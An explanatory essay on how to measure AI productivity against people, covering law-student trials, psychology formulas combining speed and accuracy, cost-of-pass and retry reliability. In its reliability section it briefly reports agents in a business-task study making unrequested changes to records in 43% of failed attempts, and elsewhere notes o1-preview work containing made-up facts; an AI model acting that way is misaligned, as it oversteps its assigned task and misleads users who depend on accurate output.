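Legal drafting rarely has a single right answer, so experiments on it depend on grades. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) enrolled 60 law students at the University of Minnesota, replaced those who dropped out, and ended with 59. Each student drafted a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo. Everyone first had about two hours of video training on GPT-4.

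The students recorded their own time. They received flat pay and were told to act as if the client were sensitive to fees, so they had little reason to linger. For each task, one researcher graded all the work without knowing who had used AI or how long they had taken. The grader followed a rubric and used the law school's usual 4.0 scale, without a curve.

Choi and colleagues report quality and time separately. GPT-4 clearly improved the grade only on the contract task, but it saved a statistically significant amount of time on all four tasks. The last three columns below show the average grade divided by the average time, each using a different zero point for the grades.

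| Task | Grade without and with GPT-4 | Minutes without and with GPT-4 | Gain per minute, zero at 0 | Zero at 2.0 | Zero at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14, 3.31 | 161, 122 | +39% | +51% | +67% |
| Contract | 3.00, 3.24 | 70, 48 | +58% | +82% | +117% |
| Handbook | 3.20, 3.26 | 37, 29 | +29% | +33% | +37% |
| Client memo | 2.92, 2.85 | 244, 216 | +11% | +5% | −6% |

On three tasks the assisted work was faster and, on average, better, so a higher zero only increases the gain. The gain on the contract doubles between the first choice of zero and the last. On the client memo, the gain disappears if memos graded about 2.3, roughly a C+, count as worthless. A law firm might well score them that way if a partner would have to rewrite such a memo from scratch.

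The reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. The difference in memo grades was small, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 points worse with GPT-4 to 0.18 better. The time saving may also be underestimated. Students had at most five hours for the memo, and those without AI averaged more than four, so some of them probably ran out of time.

When a grade of 0 counts as zero quality, speed can change quality divided by time far more than the grade can. A student whose unaided complaint earned the average grade of 3.14 could raise the ratio by at most 27% by earning a perfect 4.0, while halving the time would raise it by 100%.

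*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with two newer tools, both since superseded. One was OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and the other was Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. The trial had 127 students, who each did two tasks unaided, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The tasks included a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement and a persuasive letter. The paper reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

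The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as overall quality divided by the minutes students report spending. Law professors grade accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and overall quality is the average of the five grades. The researchers filed the registration in December 2024, after the students had finished, so it doesn't show that they chose the formula before seeing any results.

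Because the grades start at 1, the formula gives credit for worthless work. A memo with the lowest grade on every criterion, handed in after 5 minutes, would earn 0.2 points per minute, while a perfect memo that took an hour would earn 0.12.

Setting the zero point of the quality scale higher would probably increase most of the reported gains, because the tools tended to improve quality as well as speed. Suppose a tool raises the average grade from 4 to 4.8 and cuts the time by a quarter. Productivity rises by 60% as registered, by 69% after subtracting 1 from each grade, and by 140% after subtracting 3. The tools did help, but a law firm can infer little from a figure such as 130% about how much more useful work it would get.

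The gains also seem to depend on how the researchers averaged. According to LawNext, a March 2025 version of the paper reported quality gains of up to 15% for Vincent AI and 28% for o1-preview, and time savings of up to 37% and 28%. Even if each tool's largest quality gain and largest time saving had come on the same task, productivity would have risen by only about 83% for Vincent AI and 78% for o1-preview, but that version reported gains of up to 115% and 140%. The researchers probably calculated a rate for each student and then averaged the rates, which gives extra weight to people who finish very quickly. For example, if two students each earn 5 points, one in 20 minutes and the other in 100, their average rate is 0.15 points per minute, but their total points divided by their total time is 0.083.

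Averaging the five criteria can hide a serious fault, since accuracy makes up only a fifth of the grade. A memo that cites an invented case might get 1 for accuracy and 6 for everything else, giving it the same average as a memo with a 5 on every criterion. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that graders found 11 made-up facts in work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 in unaided work. The tools mostly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism, and neither consistently improved accuracy. For a court filing, scoring any document with an invented case as zero would be safer.

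Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that in a later Minnesota trial with about 100 students, those who used AI to synthesise legal materials improved their work by 50% to 70%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the grading scale. On a 1-to-7 scale, going from 3 to 4.8 is a 60% improvement, but the same gain is 90% if the scale is shifted so that the worst grade is zero.

### The spread and size of errors

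Two workers with the same average score can carry very different risks. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving an AI model the task from a 2016 statistics competition. Contestants had to write one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets they couldn't see. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects and could measure each estimate's error. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had entered. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, since superseded, and collected 20 separate programs.

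| Result | Programs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Comparable to middle-ranking human entries | 8 |
| Ran, but did worse than that | 4 |
| Ran, with extreme errors | 5 |
| Failed to run | 3 |

The error measure was the root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight. It was expressed in standard deviations of the outcome, and by convention an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large. The five extreme programs had errors of about 3; 1,160; 2,573; 112 billion; and 219 billion. The human entries varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

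No single score describes these 20 programs well. The average error of the 17 that ran is about 19 billion, but almost all of that comes from two programs, and the average doesn't show that eight were respectable. The pass rate, which is 40% if middle-ranking work counts as a pass, doesn't distinguish programs that won't start from those that run and give absurd estimates, though only the latter can mislead anyone. Errors in the billions are fairly easy to notice, so the program with an error of 3 may be the most dangerous of the five.

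The human teams chose what to submit, while all 20 of the model's programs counted, so part of the difference in spread may come from people discarding their own failures. Discarding failures still helps anyone who has to rely on the work.

Perrett and colleagues compared quality, not speed, using an error measure in which lower is better. Dividing that error by time would give slower work a better score. For example, an error of 0.1 after one hour gives 0.1 per hour, while the same error after ten hours gives 0.01. Counting acceptable programs per hour corrects this but hides the size of the errors, so anyone using that rate should also publish the number of failures and the worst errors.

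## Choosing a formula that combines speed and accuracy

Accuracy per minute is one way to combine speed and accuracy. Psychologists have proposed several others since the 1970s, mostly for experiments in which people make simple choices in about a second, such as whether a string of letters is a word. The formulas can rank the same workers differently because each adds a different time penalty for a wrong answer.

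### Four formulas

Townsend and Ashby proposed the inverse efficiency score in 1978:

*inverse efficiency score = mean time of correct answers ÷ share correct*

A lower score is better. Bruyer and Brysbaert (2011), in *Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology*, give an example in which someone averages 652 milliseconds and gets 5% of the answers wrong. Dividing 652 by 0.95 gives 686 milliseconds, so the errors add 34 milliseconds to the score. In the invented case from the start, the person scores 30 ÷ 0.9 = 33.3 minutes and the AI system scores 2 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3 minutes.

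The rate-correct score is psychologists' name for correct answers per minute, or per any other unit of time:

*rate-correct score = correct answers ÷ total time*

*Availability of related long-term memory during and after attention focus* (Woltz and Was, 2006) introduced this measure, and Thorne independently published it the same year under the name "throughput". Higher scores are better.

In the invented case, both formulas put the AI system ahead ten to one, but they can disagree when wrong answers take longer than right ones. Suppose a worker gets six questions right in 2 minutes each and four wrong in 8 minutes each. The inverse efficiency score is still 3.3 minutes, because it ignores time spent on wrong answers. The rate-correct score counts all 44 minutes, which works out to 7.3 minutes per correct answer. It is therefore safer for an AI agent that works longest on the problems it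 fails.

The other two formulas add or subtract instead of dividing. Vandierendonck (2016), in *A comparison of methods to combine speed and accuracy measures of performance*, introduced the linear integrated speed–accuracy score, or LISAS:

*LISAS = mean time of correct answers + share wrong × (standard deviation of times ÷ standard deviation of errors)*

The score adds a person's average time to their error rate, which is converted into time by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the times and dividing by the standard deviation of the error rates. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. A lower score is better. In Vandierendonck's example, someone averages 500 milliseconds with 10% errors, and the standard deviations are 100 milliseconds for time and 0.05 for error rate. The score is 500 + 0.1 × 100 ÷ 0.05 = 700 milliseconds.

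The result depends heavily on what the standard deviations describe. If the second standard deviation describes individual answers, each scored 0 for right or 1 for wrong, it is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 instead of 0.05, and the score drops to 533 milliseconds.

Liesefeld, Fu and Zimmer devised the balanced integration score in 2015 for an experiment in which people rotated shapes in their minds:

*balanced score = standardised accuracy − standardised time*

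Standardising a value means subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group averages 80% correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 20 minutes a question with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Someone who gets 90% right and takes 30 minutes a question is one standard deviation more accurate than average and two standard deviations slower, so their balanced score is 1 − 2 = −1. A score above zero is better than the group's average.

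### The diffusion model

These formulas are hard to test on real people because nobody knows how much of the difference between two people comes from ability and how much from caution. Researchers therefore test them on simulated people, mostly using the diffusion model, which Ratcliff published in 1978.

The model is a continuous version of the one-minute looks described earlier. A running total of evidence starts halfway between two boundaries, one for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. It drifts towards the right answer at an average speed called the drift rate, but noise pushes it back and forth. The person answers when the total reaches either boundary. The model then adds a fixed time for things other than deciding, such as seeing the question and pressing a key.

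A higher drift rate makes answers both faster and more accurate, so it represents ability or an easier task. Moving the boundaries further apart makes answers slower but more accurate, because noise is less likely to carry the total all the way to the wrong boundary. The distance between them therefore represents caution. In the simplest version of the model, with drift rate *v*, distance *a*, noise *s* and fixed time *t₀*,

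*share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−va/s²))*

*mean time = t₀ + (a ÷ 2v) × (2 × share correct − 1)*

Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, set the model's noise to 4 and its fixed time to about 300 milliseconds. With those values, the model gives the following results for four imaginary people. The first three have the same ability (*v* = 0.25) but differ in caution (*a* = 60, 120 and 240). The fourth has higher ability (*v* = 0.30) and the same caution as the second (*a* = 120).

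| | Accuracy | Mean time (ms) | Inverse efficiency (ms) | Correct per second | LISAS (ms) | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 72% | 352 | 490 | 2.04 | 379 | −0.51 |
| Moderate | 87% | 476 | 549 | 1.82 | 530 | 0.24 |
| Cautious | 98% | 758 | 776 | 1.29 | 806 | −0.47 |
| More able, moderate | 90% | 462 | 511 | 1.96 | 502 | 0.74 |

The first three formulas all put the hasty person ahead of the more able one. Only the balanced score puts the more able person first. But caution still affects the balanced score, which is much better for the moderate person than for the hasty or cautious person, even though all three are equally able.

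The balanced score ranks the moderate person above both the hasty and the cautious person because each extra percentage point of accuracy takes more time as people slow down. Going from hasty to moderate adds about 8 milliseconds per point, while going from moderate to cautious adds about 26. The balanced score treats every point as worth the same amount of time, which is the standard deviation of the times divided by that of the accuracies. For these four people, that is 16 milliseconds, so going from hasty to moderate raises the score and going from moderate to cautious lowers it.

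The two ratio formulas work in a narrower range of cases. Vandierendonck shows that dividing cancels a trade-off only if time and accuracy change by the same factor. Someone who is already right 87% of the time can increase accuracy by at most 15%. If that person takes 50% longer, both ratios get worse, even with every answer correct.

Stafford and colleagues recommend fitting the diffusion model to people's answers, which avoids having to choose how much weight to give speed relative to accuracy. A simplified version of the model needs only the share of correct answers and the mean and variance of the response times. Liesefeld and Janczyk agree that fitting the model is better in many ways, and offer the balanced score for cases where the model doesn't suit the task or isn't practical.

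### The dispute over the formulas

Bruyer and Brysbaert advise researchers not to rely on the inverse efficiency score alone. They tested it on data for 38,335 French words, with 25 people judging whether each was a real word. People recognise common words faster and more accurately than rare ones, so a useful combination of speed and accuracy should depend strongly on how common a word is. Word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% of the variation in inverse efficiency scores. For words that at least 90% of people got right, word frequency explained 28% of the variation in both.

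The formula does badly at low accuracy because dividing by the share of correct answers penalises each additional error more than the one before. It multiplies the time by 1.1 at 90% accuracy, 1.4 at 70% and 1.7 at 60%. One or two chance errors can then change the score more than the effect under study, especially in a test with only 20 questions. Bruyer and Brysbaert advise against using the formula below 90% accuracy. They also note that Townsend and Ashby themselves warned against using it when there is a speed–accuracy trade-off.

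*Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* (Vandierendonck, 2018) tried three of the formulas on 13 real experiments in which people switched between tasks, such as judging whether a number was odd and judging whether it was large. The rate-correct score produced the most strong effects that the separate time and accuracy data didn't support. Vandierendonck recommended avoiding it and using inverse efficiency only when errors are rare, but considered LISAS valid. Speed and accuracy mostly changed in the same direction in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about how the formulas handle a trade-off.

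Liesefeld and Janczyk see handling the trade-off between speed and accuracy as the main purpose of a combined score, so the score should stay the same if people change only their caution. Their first simulation, published in 2019, tested this with 60 levels of caution and 6 drift rates. They simulated 100 experiments for each of the 360 combinations, with 20 participants per experiment answering 100 questions each. They then compared groups with the same average ability but different levels of caution.

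LISAS, average time alone, and accuracy alone each showed a statistically significant difference in almost every comparison, except when the two levels of caution were nearly the same. The two ratio formulas were also strongly affected when one group was much more cautious than the other. The balanced score was the least affected in nearly every comparison, and all four formulas still detected real differences in ability. However, when the simulation compared three levels of caution at once, the balanced score produced a false alarm about 50% to 60% of the time, compared with about 5% for a score completely unaffected by caution.

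Vandierendonck responded in 2021 with four simulations in which the same simulated people worked under every condition. The trade-off between speed and accuracy left LISAS and the balanced score unaffected only in the first simulation, where by design every gain in speed came with a matching loss of accuracy. In the other three, which used the diffusion model, the trade-off affected the scores from every formula. Vandierendonck concluded that researchers shouldn't use any of these formulas to remove a trade-off. Mixing easy and hard questions in random order is better, because people then can't choose a different pace for each kind.

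Vandierendonck also prefers LISAS to the balanced score because a person's LISAS doesn't depend on who else took the test. The average balanced score of any sample is zero, so it can't show that one sample did better than another.

In these simulations, Vandierendonck had mistakenly calculated the balanced score using the spread of individual answers instead of the spread of people's averages. Vandierendonck (2021) recalculated the results in *Correction* and found that the balanced score reacted to the trade-off in all 40 versions of the second simulation, rather than 39. The conclusions stayed the same.

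In their 2022 reply, Liesefeld and Janczyk accept that the correctly calculated score still changes with the speed-accuracy trade-off in Vandierendonck's simulated data, but they argue that the data are unrealistic. Real people who are fast under one condition are usually fast under another, but the simulated people showed almost no such consistency. Their accuracy also hardly changed with caution. At the smallest step, time changed by about 7 milliseconds and errors by 0.14 percentage points, so a formula would have to add 50 milliseconds per percentage point of errors to offset the change in time.

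They also ran a new simulation of 1,000 experiments, each with 20 participants who each worked at two slightly different levels of caution. Greater caution raised the average time from 487 to 510 milliseconds and accuracy from about 87% to 89%. LISAS gave a false alarm in 85.0% of the experiments, and the balanced score did so in 6.7%.

The averages Liesefeld and Janczyk report show that the two formulas differ because of the choice of standard deviation. LISAS added about 4.5 milliseconds for each percentage point of errors, so the improvement in accuracy offset only 7 of the 23 extra milliseconds. Liesefeld and Janczyk then replaced the standard deviation of individual answers in the LISAS formula with the standard deviation of people's averages. This raised the penalty to about 15 milliseconds per percentage point, and the average score barely changed, going from 679 to 678.

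But this simulation favored the balanced score. The simulated people differed in caution and slightly in fixed time, but not in ability. Their speed and accuracy therefore varied along the trade-off between the two, and dividing the standard deviation of time by that of accuracy gave almost exactly the right exchange rate. People in a real group also differ in ability, which changes the rate. In the table of four imaginary people, for example, the more able person is 3.8 points more accurate than the moderate one and 14 milliseconds faster. Differences like that spread out accuracy much more than time, so they would make each point of accuracy count for too few milliseconds.

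Both sides' results are therefore believable, and which apply depends on how the people in a study differ. A researcher can check this by having the same people work at two speeds and measuring how much more time they take for each extra point of accuracy. If the balanced score weighs time against accuracy at close to that rate, it will mostly cancel the trade-off. Narraway, Liesefeld and Janczyk are now extending the simulations to more settings and formulas in *A Systematic Investigation of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Within-Subject Designs*.

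### Using the formulas to compare AI with people

The time differences in these simulations are small compared with those between AI systems and people. The cautious person in the table takes about twice as long as the hasty one, while a person can take a hundred times as long as an AI system.

Accuracy varies much less than speed can, so speed usually determines the result of a ratio formula. In the invented case, the person is 1.5 times as accurate, but the AI system is 15 times as fast. An AI system with 1% accuracy would tie with a person who was always right if it was 100 times as fast. Time can dominate a ratio even when only people are involved. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* tested people's sense of number and found that an efficiency score correlated highly with average time but with none of the accuracy-based measures.

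LISAS adds little penalty for an AI system's errors when the system's times vary little. Suppose that in the invented case, the standard deviation of times is 10 minutes for the person and half a minute for the AI system. If each side's score uses its own standard deviations, the person's 10% error rate adds 3.3 minutes, while the AI system's 40% error rate adds only 24 seconds. An AI system that always took the same time would get no penalty for its errors. Vandierendonck designed the formula to compare conditions within the same person, and advises using the standard deviations of the whole sample when comparing different people. The result then depends on who is in the sample, as it does with the balanced score.

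The balanced score has a more basic problem when there are only two contestants. The average of two numbers lies halfway between them, and their standard deviation is half the distance between them. Each number is therefore exactly one standard deviation from the average, and standardising always gives +1 and −1:

*person: accuracy +1, time +1, so the balanced score is 1 − 1 = 0*

*AI system: accuracy −1, time −1, so the balanced score is −1 − (−1) = 0*

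Any two different numbers standardise to +1 and −1, so when two contestants' standardised scores for speed and accuracy are added, the size of a lead has no effect. If one contestant is faster and the other is more accurate, they tie, whether the AI system is 2% faster or a hundred times as fast, and whether its accuracy is 89% or 5%. If one contestant is both faster and more accurate, the scores are always +2 and −2. Taking logarithms of the times first doesn't help.

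Adding a third contestant breaks the tie, but it can do so in either direction.

| Third contestant | Person's score | AI system's score | Third contestant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% correct in 60 minutes | 1.25 | −0.01 | −1.24 |
| 20% correct in 16 minutes | −0.06 | 1.34 | −1.28 |

The third contestant comes last in both cases but determines which of the other two wins. A very slow contestant spreads out the times, which makes the AI system's 28-minute lead look smaller. A very inaccurate one spreads out the accuracies, which makes the person's 30-point lead look smaller.

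Even in a large group, balanced scores can come close to a tie if the group consists of two separate clusters. Suppose 50 people average 90% accuracy in 30 minutes and 50 AI systems average 60% in 2 minutes. The standard deviation of accuracy is 10 points for both, and the standard deviation of time is 5 minutes for the people and half a minute for the AI systems. The average balanced score is then −0.14 for the people and 0.14 for the AI systems. If the AI systems averaged 18 seconds instead of 2 minutes, the scores would be the same to two decimal places. The AI systems stay slightly ahead only because the two clusters overlap less in time than in accuracy.

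The same arithmetic probably explains part of the balanced score's success in the 2019 simulation. When two groups differ greatly in caution, most of the variation lies between the groups, which pushes their average scores towards a tie. The arithmetic does not force a tie among three groups, which fits the much higher rate of false alarms.

The balanced score therefore needs a large reference group that is relevant to the comparison. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (Robson, Tangen and Searston, 2021) used the score to compare 44 fingerprint examiners with 44 novices matched for age, gender and education. Both groups searched for small fragments in images of fingerprints. A study comparing an AI system with a person could score both against the averages and standard deviations of a large sample of people qualified to do the job.

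Even then, the weight given to an error depends on how widely accuracy and time vary in the group, not on how much harm a wrong answer does. The group described earlier averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points and 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. Relative to that group, the person in the invented case scores −1 and the AI system scores −2 + 3.6 = 1.6. In another group with the same averages but standard deviations of 5 points and 10 minutes, the person scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the AI system scores −4 + 1.8 = −2.2. A percentage point of accuracy counts as much as half a minute in the first group and 2 minutes in the second.

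Standardising also limits the reward for speed. In the first group, cutting the AI system's time from 2 minutes to 12 seconds raises its score only from 1.6 to 1.96, whereas its rate-correct score would rise tenfold. Even an instant answer would raise the standardised score only to 2. This small increase is reasonable if a client only needs the answer within the hour, but it would greatly understate the benefit to someone with thousands of questions to get through.

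All these formulas make most sense when speed and errors come from the same process. Vandierendonck gives a counterexample in which people learn to sort objects by an unknown rule. They make mistakes because they haven't found the rule yet, so you can infer little about their speed from their errors. An AI system can likewise be wrong because it lacks knowledge, and a faster server can halve its time without changing its answers. Its balanced score would then improve even though its ability and caution had stayed the same.

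| Formula | What it assumes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse efficiency score | Time spent on wrong answers doesn't matter, and speed and accuracy improve together | Similar workers who are at least 90% accurate |
| Rate-correct score, or throughput | A wrong answer costs only the time spent on it | AI against people, if that is true of the job |
| LISAS | The spread of times and errors gives a fair price for an error | The same people under different conditions, with the questions in random order |
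| Balanced integration score | Accuracy and time matter equally, relative to their spread in the reference group | Many workers with overlapping times and accuracies, and never just two contestants |
| Diffusion model | Each answer comes from evidence building up to a boundary | Many quick choices between two options |

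## When correct answers per minute is the right measure

Correct answers per minute charges a wrong answer only for the time it took. That charge is fair when a worker can throw the wrong answer away and try again. Suppose an attempt takes *t* minutes on average and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts, and a free check shows whether the answer is right. Let *E* be the expected time to a correct answer. The worker spends *t* minutes on the first attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, is then back at the start:

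*E = t + (1 − p) × E, so E = t ÷ p*

This is the inverse of correct answers per minute, *p ÷ t*. In the invented case, it comes to 33.3 minutes for the person and 3.3 for the AI system, the same as their inverse efficiency scores. If the check takes up someone's time, *t* must include that time too.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the same formula with money in place of time:

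*cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success*

Money is often the better unit for comparing AI with people, because their time costs different amounts. If the person costs $60 an hour and the AI system $6, a correct answer costs $33.33 from the person and $0.33 from the AI system, so the AI system's tenfold advantage in time becomes a hundredfold advantage in cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the cost per success must include failed attempts, recovery from them and review effort.

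Erol and colleagues compared ten models, all since superseded, with human experts. They assumed that a qualified expert is always right, so an expert's cost-of-pass is hourly pay multiplied by time. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they estimated 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58 a question. For the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, they estimated 12 minutes and up to $20 a problem. They ran each model eight times on every problem, then used the model's cost or the expert's for that problem, whichever was lower.

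OpenAI's o3-mini got 77% of AIME attempts right at about 2 cents per attempt. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives about 3 cents per correct answer, but Erol and colleagues report $2.03. The formula gives an infinite cost for a problem that the model never solves, so the expert has to do those problems. Three such problems out of 30, at $20 each, would add $2.00 to the average, which is nearly all of the reported cost.

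### Tasks that come close

Experimental economists who study effort often pay people a fixed amount for each correct answer on many short tasks, such as adding numbers. A computer generates the tasks and checks the answers, so a participant's hourly earnings are the number of correct answers per hour multiplied by that amount.

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on eight of these tasks, running each task 20 times per model. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the solution exactly. Across models, accuracy was 100% on adding three numbers and 94% on decoding letters with a lookup table, but only 27% on counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits and 25% on small Sudokus.

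GPT-5.4, one of the two most accurate models in the study, got 82.5% right. At 25 cents per correct answer, 20 runs would earn $4.13. Belotti and colleagues put the gain after costs at $3.92, so the runs cost about 20 cents, or a little over 1 cent per correct answer. The study reports costs instead of times, but it cut off every response at two minutes, so one copy of the model would produce at least about 25 correct answers an hour.

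Correct answers per minute suits these tasks partly because nobody has to retry a failed one. A model that gets a Sudoku wrong loses the time it spent and goes on to a new puzzle. But Belotti and colleagues note that people typically improve with practice or tire over a session, while a model's accuracy stays flat, so a person's rate over ten minutes may not hold for a whole day.

### When failures repeat

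Suppose an AI system always succeeds on half of 100 tasks and never on the other half. Its average accuracy is 50%. At 2 minutes an attempt, *t ÷ p* predicts 4 minutes a task, or 400 minutes for all 100. But the system finishes 50 tasks in the first 200 minutes and never finishes the other 50, however many times it retries them.

Milder differences between tasks also matter. If the system succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% on the rest, the easy tasks take 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones take 10, so the overall average is 5.6. The system's average accuracy of 50% would suggest only two attempts per task. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when tasks differ in difficulty, retrying always solves fewer of them than the average success rate implies.

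Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how often failures repeat in business work. They had 18 models handle 507 tasks for simulated customers and employees, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. A program then compared the resulting database with the correct one. Two of the models had almost the same average:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
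|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some attempts | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |
| Cost per success, including failed attempts | $0.29 | $0.24 |

If GPT-6 Astra had a 58.3% chance of solving each task, it would almost certainly have solved all 507 at least once in 20 attempts. With 20 attempts and a reliable way to check answers, Kimi-K3 would finish 94% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 71%. A business that gets only one attempt might still prefer GPT-6 Astra, because the business can learn which tasks the model solves every time. Among the 18 models, GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth on cost per success but second on cost per task solved in all 20 attempts.

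*Bank-World* (2026) found a similar split when an Opus model tried 25 banking tasks eight times each. It passed six tasks every time and failed eight every time. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a run of failures doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. A model with a 5% chance of passing a task will fail it 20 times in a row 36% of the time.

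Retrying can also make things worse. Li and colleagues restored all the records before each attempt, which a real business often can't do. In 43% of the failed attempts they examined, which came from 12 of the models, the model had made a change that the task didn't call for. Without a reset, the next attempt would first have to undo that change, for example by reversing a refund or restoring a booking.

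The usual solution is to limit the number of attempts and give the remaining tasks to someone else. Suppose that in the invented example, the AI system always gets the same 60% of questions right and never the others. If it tries each question once and the person does the ones it fails, a correct answer takes 2 + 0.4 × 33.3 = 15.3 minutes on average. That is less than half the time the person would take alone, but more than four times the 3.3 minutes calculated from the AI system's rate.

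### When wrong answers do harm

If nobody catches a wrong answer, it may cost much more than the time it took to produce. The rate then needs a term for the loss:

*value per minute = (p × value − (1 − p) × loss) ÷ t*

*Value* is the worth of a correct answer, and *loss* is the harm done by a wrong one. The table applies the formula to the invented case, with *value* set to 1.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Person, value per hour | AI system, value per hour | AI system at twice the speed |
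|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 18 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −6 | −12 |

The person overtakes the AI system once a wrong answer does about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Above 1.5 times, the AI system does more harm than good, and a faster server makes it do that harm sooner, even though doubling the server's speed would double correct answers per minute in every row. In general, work at accuracy *p* is worth having only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than *p ÷ (1 − p)* times the value of a correct one. That limit is 1.5 times at 60% accuracy and 9 times at 90%.

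The loss matters even on tests, as random guessing shows. Erol and colleagues told a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was about 0.02 cents, while the best result for a model that wasn't guessing at random, with the expert as backup, was $8.07. If checking answers were free, the guessing model would be a bargain, because someone could let it guess until it was right. But three in four of its answers are wrong, and without a free check nobody knows which.

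Erol and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a penalty for failed attempts. With four options, deducting one third of a correct answer's value for each wrong answer brings the guesser's score to zero on average. This is the standard correction for guessing in another form, so anyone who uses that correction already penalizes wrong answers, though probably much less than a hospital or a court would.

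### When one good answer is enough

A rate counts every answer, but many jobs need only one. Suppose that in an hour an AI system writes ten drafts of a contract, each worth 3 points out of 10, and a lawyer writes one worth 9. The AI system produces 30 points an hour and the lawyer 9, but the client can sign only one contract, and the lawyer's draft is better than any of the AI system's.

When questions have right answers, the result of the comparison depends on whether anyone can recognise the right one. The AI system can make 15 attempts in the 30 minutes the person needs for one. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the attempts are independent.

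| How the AI system's answer is chosen | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Most common answer in 15 attempts | 79% |
| A perfect check on up to 15 attempts | Over 99.99% |

Without a check on its answers, the AI system scores below the person's 90% even after 15 attempts, although it gives ten times as many correct answers per minute.

In practice, attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, which makes voting less useful. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small, old model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer turned up at least once for 88% of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only 45%, and that share had levelled off by about 64 attempts. When the most common answer is wrong, more attempts make it more likely to win the vote. Bay and Yearick say that few fields have a reliable way to check answers, and the ones they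 name are computer code with tests, formal proofs and numerical answers with a key. It can be better to let the system work longer on a single attempt, though the returns to extra time usually diminish.

An unreliable check can even make an AI system look faster. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as *b ÷ (a + b)*, where *a* is the probability that an attempt is right and passes the check, and *b* is the probability that it is wrong and passes. Li and colleagues found that 67% of failed attempts ended normally, had changed something in the records and showed no error in the last step. A check based only on those signs would have accepted these attempts.

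Suppose the AI system in the invented case has a check that passes every right answer and 67% of wrong ones. Then *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.27, so 31% of accepted answers are wrong. The average time to an accepted answer falls from 3.3 minutes to 2.3, because the system also stops when the check passes a wrong answer.

### When AI copies run in parallel

Correct answers per minute also rise when someone runs more copies of the same system. A hundred copies of the AI system in the invented case would give 30 correct answers a minute instead of 0.3, although each copy would be no faster or more accurate.

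Running several copies in parallel on a single question gets a correct answer sooner but costs more. If checking answers is free, five copies have a 99% chance of producing a correct answer within 2 minutes. They use 10 minutes of machine time, whereas one copy that retries until it succeeds uses 3.3 minutes on average. Paying three times as much may be sensible in an emergency but wasteful for a report due next week.

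The choice of unit can therefore change which method looks best. Erol and colleagues found that taking the most common of three or four answers did not lower cost-of-pass on any of their six main benchmarks. They point out that the same method could do well if the measure were time, since generating several answers in parallel takes about as long as generating one.

### A quick test

Correct answers per minute is a good measure for a job if a worker ten times as fast and a tenth as accurate would be just as useful. For the AI system in the invented case, that change would leave the rate the same but raise the number of wrong answers from 12 an hour to 282. The two versions would be almost equally useful for sums that a computer checks automatically, but clearly not for refunds or legal advice.

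If the slower, more accurate version would be better, the reason suggests what to report instead:

- If failures repeat, give the share of tasks solved within a fixed number of attempts, and the time for someone else to do the rest.
- If wrong answers do harm, subtract the loss before dividing by time.
- If the job needs one answer, give the chance that the answer handed over is right, and how long it took.

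The test doesn't show whether the speed came from running extra copies of the AI. A reader needs the number of copies or the cost per correct answer to determine that.

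## Adding the time to check and repair AI work

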